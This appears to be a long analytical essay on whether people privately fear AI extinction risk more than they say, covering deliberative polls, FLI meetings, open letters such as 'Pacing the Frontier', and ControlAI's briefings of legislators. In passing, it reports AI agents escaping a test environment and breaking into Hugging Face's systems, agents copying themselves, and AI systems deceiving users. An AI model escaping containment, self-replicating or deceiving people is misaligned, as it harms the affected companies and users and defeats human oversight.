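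In June 2023, about 1,000 people took part in an online exercise on AI risk. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants compared pairs of statements about what mattered most for making AI safe, and could add their own. Someone who feared extinction could therefore raise it even if the organisers had not. The exercise provides little evidence about how conversation affects what people say, because participants compared statements on a screen instead of discussing them in a group.

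Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept, but badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. On this view, an assembly could usefully consider extinction risk without estimating its probability. Its members could hear that experts' estimates range from well under 1% to over 20%, then discuss how small the risk would have to be before they would let companies continue.

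### Looking for hidden concern

These cases show that discussion can change people's private views of AI, and that more discussion does not always increase worry. They are much weaker evidence about hidden fear of extinction. Meta's forum, the largest of the AI cases, focused on how chatbots should behave, and people can like chatbots while fearing what comes later, as the YouGov poll for Yahoo News suggested.

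Participants in a deliberative poll are also less likely to hide their concerns, because they talk to strangers who have no power over their careers and whom they may never meet again. The discussion may therefore have little to reveal. A poll of the general public cannot show how an engineer would behave in front of her manager.

The lab could still look for hidden concern with little extra work. It could add a question about extinction from AI to both questionnaires, for participants and the control group, and include the subject in the briefing and discussions. Researchers could then use the transcripts to compare what each person told her group with her private answers. If many people ticked "very worried" on the first questionnaire but told their group that the idea was far-fetched, they would have been hiding their concern even from strangers.

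## Closed meetings and letters that turned private concern into public statements

AI researchers with doubts about their field have to raise them with colleagues and with people who review their papers or fund their laboratories, whereas participants in a deliberative poll talk to strangers. Since 2015 several organisations have tried to make these doubts easier to raise, at first through closed meetings and later through short texts that hundreds of people could sign together.

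### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with specialists in economics, law and ethics. Attendees included Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, and Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind.

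FLI kept journalists out and applied a version of the Chatham House Rule. Under the usual rule, people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. FLI also asked attendees not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

A rule like this protects a speaker from people outside the room. If a researcher says over dinner that her own field frightens her, her employer should not read about it the next day. But everyone at the table still knows who said it, including the professor who may later judge her grant application. In Blair and colleagues' terms, the rule stops only some of the people she has in mind from learning her answer.

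After the meeting, FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people eventually signed it. The letter mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and only an attached list of research topics discusses machines escaping human control, so people could sign without admitting to any fear. Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, has credited the meeting with making AI safety a mainstream subject, but he was describing an event he hosted. FLI did not publish a survey of the guests' views before and after, so it is unclear whether they changed their minds in San Juan, found out that others already agreed with them, or simply liked the letter.

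FLI's second large meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. This time the hosts wanted more than a hundred guests to agree on a set of principles for AI:

1. FLI collected proposals from existing reports on AI and asked the guests for comments before they arrived.
2. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles and rewrote some of them.
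3. FLI surveyed all the guests on the resulting versions.
4. It kept a principle only if at least 90% of them supported it.

Twenty-three principles made the final list, and FLI published them for anyone to sign. One is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

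The procedure resembles Grace's scale of increasing company, since the guests commented alone, then talked in small groups, and finally took a public position. With a hundred people voting, eleven could block a principle, so the published list contains only principles that almost nobody at Asilomar objected to. It is weak evidence of how worried the typical guest was.

The 90% rule also can't show what AI researchers in general thought, because FLI chose whom to invite. Suppose 60% of researchers agree with a principle, and those who agree are six times as likely to be at the meeting as those who don't. Then 90% of the guests will agree (a ratio of 3.6 to 0.4), and the principle will pass even if the meeting changes no one's mind. But a guest who had thought she was one of five worried people in her field could still learn a lot from meeting a hundred others.

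### Twenty-two words in 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In one 22-word sentence, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by then, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

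The Center wrote in its introduction that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues were worried, when many expressed concern in private. Hendrycks based this claim of pluralistic ignorance on what people had told him, not on a survey.

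AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers had already given some public evidence of concern, but an engineer who read it alone could not tell how many of her colleagues had read it too. The extinction statement was signed by people everyone in the field recognised, and newspapers around the world reported it on the same day. After that, she could mention extinction at lunch and assume that the others knew who had signed. She could also cite Hinton's concern instead of her own. Grace thinks this kind of excuse helps people leave a room that may be on fire.

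Hendrycks said the statement was short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it. Ten weeks earlier, FLI had published a much longer letter, in which it asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter collected tens of thousands of signatures (some early ones were fake, and volunteers had to check the rest), but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. All three signed the one-sentence statement in May. Their private views are unlikely to have changed that much in ten weeks, but the May statement contained no request for them to act.

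The best-known signatories were also probably not revealing something they had hidden. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton had left Google a few weeks before the statement so that he could speak freely, but he also said that he had only recently stopped believing such systems were decades away. If so, he disclosed his new view within a few months of forming it. Hendrycks's description may fit the less famous signatories better, but most of them have not said when they began to worry.

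### Scientists from China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with two Chinese colleagues, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At each meeting, a few dozen invited scientists and policy specialists talk privately for a few days and then issue a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

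A signature on such a statement helps scientists in the other country argue for restraint at home. When an American scientist is told that China would never agree, she can point to the eminent Chinese researchers who signed the same text, although the statement commits neither government.

The participants negotiated the wording of the statements together, so the statements may not show what each person privately thought. A citizens' assembly's recommendations have the same weakness. The meetings are also a poor test of whether discussion persuades people, because the conveners were looking for people willing to discuss catastrophic risk. Bengio and Russell, for example, had both signed the *Statement on AI Risk* five months before the first meeting.

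### Thirteen employees in 2024

Scientists with university posts can usually speak about AI without losing their jobs, but employees of AI companies have more at stake. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding people to criticise them, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

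Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places the letter in a wave of protest that began a month earlier, when OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very capable AI, and several other safety staff followed him. Platformer also wrote that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. With so few people this could partly be luck, but it is what one would expect if people were keeping quiet out of fear of their employer rather than fear of looking foolish.

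Until May 2024, OpenAI also discouraged public criticism by asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, refused and expected to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

An engineer who keeps quiet because of a contract knows that her colleagues are worried. Telling her that she isn't alone won't help, and neither will a friendlier meeting. She needs a lawyer, or a company that changes the contract. But from the outside, her silence looks the same as that of a colleague who is afraid of being laughed at or one who isn't worried.

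### Pacing the Frontier

The largest staff letter on AI risk appeared on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the work, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

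One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Staff passed the letter round before anyone published it. According to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the petition, people at Google DeepMind had also received it, and nobody knew how many would sign. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

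Most people seem to have signed in private or within hours of the launch. The list had 1,134 names late on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It had 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and later reached 1,386, so about 82% of the eventual signatories were on it by the end of the first day.

In an earlier staff letter, from February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI protested against military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported a little over 200 signatories, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. About four-fifths of the signatories therefore joined a list that was already public. They could see who had signed before them, as in Granovetter's threshold model, whereas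 most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* committed before any names were public.

### Anonymous names and missing ones

On the evening of the launch, the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so about 24% of those who endorsed the text would not do so publicly. This is unusually direct evidence of a gap between what AI staff think and what they say under their own names.

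The share of anonymous signatories is still only a partial measure, because it covers only people who cared enough to sign, and they may have withheld their names to avoid journalists' phone calls rather than out of fear of colleagues. The share is lower than the 46% (6 of 13) in 2024, but the earlier group was so small that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 75%. The earlier letter also criticised the signatories' own employers, while this one made a request of the government.

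Most of the companies' employees did not sign at all. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from that evening:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

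Trask searched the website for each company's name, which can count someone twice if they also left a comment, and LinkedIn's staff numbers are approximate. But even with a perfect count, we could infer little about how many employees privately agree. If everybody saw the petition and everybody who agreed signed it, 4% agreed. If only a fifth of employees saw it in time, and only a fifth of those who agreed were willing to sign, then everyone who saw it must have agreed to produce the same 4% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1). The true share could be almost anywhere between 4% and 100%.

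Anthropic's higher share is also hard to interpret. The company may attract people who worry more about AI. Signing was also safer there, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders had signed too. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic supported the petition publicly and had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Google said it was committed to developing AI safely and Meta declined to comment. Employees at those two companies could be less sure how their managers would react if they signed.

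### Signing only if others do

The first person asked to sign a letter does not know whether anyone will follow. If few people do, she may end up on a short list where her manager can easily notice her name. Conditional signing removes this risk because the organiser keeps the names secret and publishes them only if the list reaches an agreed size. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites use it when they take people's money only if a project reaches its target.

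Promising to destroy the list of signatories unless enough people sign can have a large effect on a cautious person. In an invented example, an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that enough colleagues will sign. She values being on a successful list at 5 and being on a failed one at −10. If she signs an ordinary open letter, her expected result is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4, so she stays out. If the organiser will destroy a failed list, her expected result is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so she signs, even though her opinions of AI and of her colleagues haven't changed.

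She has to trust the organiser to keep a failed list private. If the list leaks with probability q, her expected result falls to 2 − 6q, which is positive only if q is below one third. Leaks do happen. Bloomberg reported on *Pacing the Frontier* before the organisers released it, though its report was about the petition rather than a list of names.

Organisers also have to choose a good target. Suppose fifty engineers at one company would sign a letter, but each insists on a minimum number of names, counting her own:

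| Minimum number of names | Engineers who insist on it | Engineers satisfied with this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 30 | 12 | 32 |
| 60 | 18 | 50 |

Nobody will be the first to sign an open list. A promise to publish at ten names also fails, because only six people will accept it. If the promise is to publish at 30, 32 people sign and the letter appears. If the target is 60, all 50 people sign, but that is too few to publish. A better method is to let each person state the minimum number of signatories she requires, then publish the largest group that satisfies everyone in it, which is again 32. The other 18 agree with the whole letter, but their names don't appear on it, and a reader might take them for sceptics.

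*Pacing the Frontier* does not appear to have promised a minimum number of signatories. Collecting names before release still gave signatories some of the protection a minimum would have offered, because they could ask how many others had signed. Those who were still nervous could stay anonymous.

The letter's argument also applies to whole companies, each of which might slow down if its rivals did but doesn't want to go first. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes protests at AI companies' headquarters led by Michael Trazzi, who wants chief executives to say formally that they would pause if everyone else did. Some have hinted at this in public, and Trazzi says, without giving evidence, that he has seen private messages in which two of them go further. Alexander guesses that this is true, but he is relying on the same public hints as everyone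 else.

If Trazzi is right, these executives hold a conditional view that they state only in private. They may be avoiding legal risk rather than embarrassment. Alexander mentions that companies that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust lawsuit, which would make a chief executive's lawyers nervous about even a hypothetical promise.

### What a signature means

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed to a carefully limited request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". thezvi, who admires the letter, explains that it asks for preparation rather than action, uses "pacing" where earlier letters used "pause", and does not spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagree about all three could sign.

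The signatories evidently disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive.

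thezvi concludes from the letter that many employees are "terrified". Gao may well be, but nothing in Sawyer's reasons suggests it. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signatories and that they did not want a pause, though they were concerned about the direction of the technology. That is second-hand, but it comes from more conversations than most outsiders have had.

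Vague wording also limits what becomes common knowledge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge "about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Because of the letter, everyone in the industry now knows that senior people at rival companies want a way to slow down together, and an engineer who assumed competitors would never agree has a reason to reconsider. But she still can't tell how many signers think AI might kill everyone, because Gao's signature and Sawyer's look the same on the list.

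The comments also contain a little evidence of changed minds. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been a shock even after three years of testing AI systems. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said that AI keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. Both attribute the change to the technology, not to conversations with colleagues. People tend to underestimate how much others influence them, as the students in the smoke experiment probably did, so these accounts are weak evidence that discussion played no part.

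### Pressure and organisation

Employees may also sign because their colleagues have. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back and resigned. With so many signatures, a missing name was conspicuous. People on one internet forum soon counted how many of an OpenAI research paper's ten authors had signed (five). The employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they were about to be able to sell shares in the company. Some of them no doubt wanted Altman back, but we can't tell from the letter how many would have said so anonymously.

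This kind of pressure can't explain many of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, about 90% of the staff did not. Most people at every company didn't sign, so nobody stood out by abstaining. Pressure could still have been strong within particular teams, which Trask's company-wide figures would not show. If a team leader and five of her six engineers sign, the sixth may feel that she has to.

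Wang (2026) offers a more hostile explanation in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang links the movement to the two non-profits that helped with the letter, mainly through the non-profits' funders and their leaders' past jobs and donations. For example, Page Hedley of Guidelight once worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received money from the movement's donors. Hedley also advises FRI, which ran the forecasting tournament.

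Organisers choose a petition's wording and decide whom to ask first, so it is useful to know who they are. But the links do not show that the signatories were insincere. Any letter with a thousand names needs organisers, and the two non-profits' role was public. The letter's limited request also fits badly with the campaign for a mandated slowdown that Wang describes, unless the organisers regarded the letter as a first step. The people in question do not seem to have agreed on a strategy either. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes arguments among safety advocates over whether to build a mass movement or to appear with media figures such as Tucker Carlson.

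Neither side has evidence of what employees thought before the petition reached them, which would settle this dispute. The organisers could easily have collected some by asking everyone who received the text to answer an anonymous question about whether AI progress should be slower before deciding whether to sign. If most of the people who said yes had declined to sign, there would have been a lot of hidden concern. If people who said no had signed anyway, fashion or pressure would have been the more likely explanation.

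### After the letter

Within a day or two, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the idea of being able to slow down. The letter does not fully explain these endorsements, because Anthropic had taken the same position in June, and Altman, with the Hugging Face attack fresh in his mind, said in a podcast on the day of the launch that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

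The attack also makes the letter hard to judge in other ways. It gave employees a new reason to worry, which counts as persuasion in the broad sense used here, and a respectable reason to mention worries they already had. Both would have increased the number of signatures. Nobody had surveyed the same people on the same question before the attack, so it is unclear whether a similar letter in June would have attracted far fewer signatures or nearly as many.

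ChinaTalk reported that by mid-September Amodei had asked the industry to slow down and President Trump had called the whole thing a conspiracy. Its commentators thought the attack had reached the public in a way that years of talk about extinction had not. Sun singled out Coxon's resignation post, which spread to musicians and others who had never followed the subject. Coxon, frightened and writing under his own name, may have reached more of the public than the 1,386 people who agreed on a cautious paragraph, though nobody has measured the effect of either.

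The word "pacing" spread from the letter into politics. In September, three state legislators asked the laboratories to set up a joint "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

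## Legislators briefed on AI risk in private

Some politicians got the idea of pacing AI from a public letter, while others first heard the case that AI could cause human extinction from a campaigner in a small private meeting. The campaign group ControlAI has held well over a hundred of these meetings in the United Kingdom. It wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans.

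### How a ControlAI briefing runs

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the early meetings, most of which she led with a colleague. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed over 70 politicians from several parties. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so she wrote to people without an introduction and kept following up.

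A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens by showing the politician the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the signatories' names, because she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to convince them herself that AI could kill everyone. Some politicians are surprised or uncomfortable, and she tells them she felt the same. She then explains that engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so nobody fully understands how they work. She also points out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe first.

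Finally, she asks the politician to support a public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Many were glad to have a chance to ask "silly questions". Privacy seems to have helped them admit how little they knew rather than reveal a hidden fear.

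### How many signed

About one in three of the politicians then backed the statement, or roughly 23 of the first 70. If at most 20% of the 70 (14 people) already knew AI well, at least nine signatories had known little about it before the meeting, even if all 14 signed.

Later figures come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* and from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

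| Up to | Meetings | Supporters | Signed after a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 politicians briefed | About 23 | 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 with politicians themselves | Over 100 | Not reported |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 | 48.5% |

Dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings gives 78%, but this is too high because it counts people who signed without a meeting, whom the 48.5% figure excludes. If the 48.5% rate applies to all 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a briefing. The other 47, more than a third of the supporters, signed without a briefing or before they had one.

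The success rate also seems to have risen. If about 23 people had signed after the first 70 meetings and 78 after all 160, the last 90 meetings produced about 55 signatures, a rate of 61%. Some of these signatures may have come from people briefed early who took months to decide. Supporters had also begun introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and probably chose colleagues who would be sympathetic.

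All these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some ControlAI staff and works with ControlAI. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. Outsiders can check supporters' names against ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but they can't similarly check how many people attended a meeting and declined to sign.

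### Soares's case for candour

Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who worry about AI make this mistake all the time, raising a milder concern because they assume officials will reject their real one. He thinks officials respond better to the real concern and that listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of what they believe.

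Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one thinks the main problem is. A person can do this while politely telling a senator that he is free to disagree. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists using AI lacks courage in this sense, however confident she sounds.

Soares's best example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years. If Soares remembers the dinner correctly, the guests had held back fears that the official already shared.

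Soares also describes asking for endorsements of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it publicly.

Legislators' private praise may show that they are more worried than they say in public, but a politician risks nothing by giving it. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she watches what they do afterwards. Soares says people have told him that officials probably just repeat what their supporters want to hear. A politician who does that may sound more worried at dinner with Soares than she is.

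### Objections to Soares

Commenters on Soares's post raised several objections. One thought the endorsements were weak evidence because so much depended on whom Soares had asked and which replies he quoted. Soares had already acknowledged some filtering in the post, since few of the celebrities he cold-emailed had replied. Even sincere praise from those who replied is little evidence of how a typical legislator would react.

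Another commenter warned against treating a contentious belief as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid and find it harder to say that they disagree. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. The same commenter thought the dinner showed that one official was open to a particular belief, but doubted that it showed anything about how to speak, since a more tentative guest who raised the belief might also have found the official open to it.

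A third worried that radical demands might make an audience dismiss the speaker as a crank before she could mention the Nobel laureates.

Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed. The friend, who helped draft it, thinks a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thinks the bill failed to communicate the danger, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He concedes that the veto fits both views. When a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, Soares said that, as far as he remembered, he had expected plainer language to hurt the bill's chances but improve the public debate. So he and his critics are partly judging success by different standards.

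ControlAI's results count against the prediction that the word "extinction" would repel every politician. They don't show that plain speaking works better than hedging, because the group never tried a milder statement on similar people. García Martínez also attributes the claim about extinction to famous scientists, so her success may owe more to their authority than to her candour. ControlAI could test this by choosing randomly between two openings for each meeting. But with 80 meetings per opening, the difference in signing rates would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large effect.

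### Hinton's briefing of Congress

On 16 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hinton met privately with members of Congress at the US Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, organised the meeting. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described it in advance as a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, also listed Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack, as speakers.

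Sanders invited both parties, but the only Republican who came was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC News. Nobody took minutes or testified under oath, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out, so outsiders know about the meeting only from people who spoke to reporters afterwards.

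Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to introduce safeguards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he said this during the briefing, while SBS and HuffPost Greece report that he said it afterwards. These reports therefore don't allow a reliable comparison of what he told the legislators with what he told the public.

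Some of the legislators also spoke to reporters. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said people had only minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents that had begun to copy themselves. Kennedy said even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be reason to take it seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

The briefing is unlikely to have produced these views. By 4 September, Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, told NBC that week that he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks. He had earlier objected to "artificial roadblocks" for AI companies, in remarks that Soares quoted in 2025. If Kennedy was the only Republican at the briefing, something else must have changed Cruz's emphasis, most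 likely the Hugging Face attack.

### Do legislators hide their views?

Irwin also says Congress had gone quiet about AI in public while safety concerns grew. But the Senate was in recess until 14 September, and legislators may have been quiet because they were away or busy with an election rather than because they were hiding something.

Votes would be better evidence, since they commit a legislator in public. Kennedy asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill to keep AI agents under human control, using a procedure that requires unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, objected, so there was no vote and the other senators did not have to take a position.

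A vote shows only a legislator's public position. To learn about private views, researchers with no stake in the outcome could interview legislators confidentially before a bill came up for a vote, and later compare their answers with their votes. The interviewers would need to ask about the bill as well as the risk, because a legislator who was very worried about AI might still vote against a bill she thought was badly written.

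### Why someone signs after a meeting

New information probably explains some of ControlAI's signatures. García Martínez says parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems sometimes deceive their users even though no engineer programmed them to. But about 47 people signed without a briefing, and one supporter, Viscount Camrose, presumably knew the subject already because he had been the minister for AI.

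Other supporters may have signed because their colleagues had. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which signatures came more easily, much as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. By July 2026, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), the campaign also had a prominent champion in the Lords, Luciana Berger. But García Martínez notes that deepfakes and visible progress in AI were making the subject more pressing over the same period, so the faster growth doesn't prove that supporters were following one another.

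Constituents also wrote in more often. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures directly to those emails. Members of the Lords have no constituents, yet they make up almost half of the 93 supporters at Westminster. MPs accounted for 42% of García Martínez's introductory briefings by February 2026 and about 37% of all supporters in May. If voter pressure were the main cause, MPs would probably sign more readily than peers, unless they also had more to lose by signing.

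Finally, some legislators may sign as a small favour to a pleasant visitor. lgonza considers the statement demanding to sign, but its sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. An opposition politician may also enjoy reminding the government of a broken promise. Gates's interviews with researchers suggest that agreement in a friendly conversation can be a poor predictor of what people do next.

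Some politicians went further. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Even if all 11 had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. The other signatories may agree with the amendment but were never asked to sponsor it. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, which makes them a fairly safe way to express concern.

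### Records that would help

ControlAI could learn a good deal by logging everyone it invites, including those who decline. For each person, it would record who arranged the introduction, how many constituents had written and which colleagues had signed by then, and whether the person signed in the room or later. A university could separately ask the politicians how worried they were before and after the briefing, and promise not to show ControlAI any individual's answers.

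| Reason for signing | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| New information | Confidential answers become more worried after the briefing, especially among people who knew little |
| Colleagues' signatures | More people sign when the briefer shows them a list of colleagues who already have |
| Constituents' worries | MPs sign soon after a burst of emails, whether or not they have had a briefing |
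| A small favour | People sign in the room, but their confidential answers do not change and they do little afterwards |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, so a log alone would not separate their effects. An MP whose friends have all signed may also represent a constituency with many worried voters. ControlAI could therefore decide at random which politicians see the list of colleagues before it asks for their support. It could also make a random half of those who accept an invitation wait three months for their briefing. Anyone who signed while waiting would have signed without a briefing, and the difference in signatures between the two halves would show how many the meetings produced.
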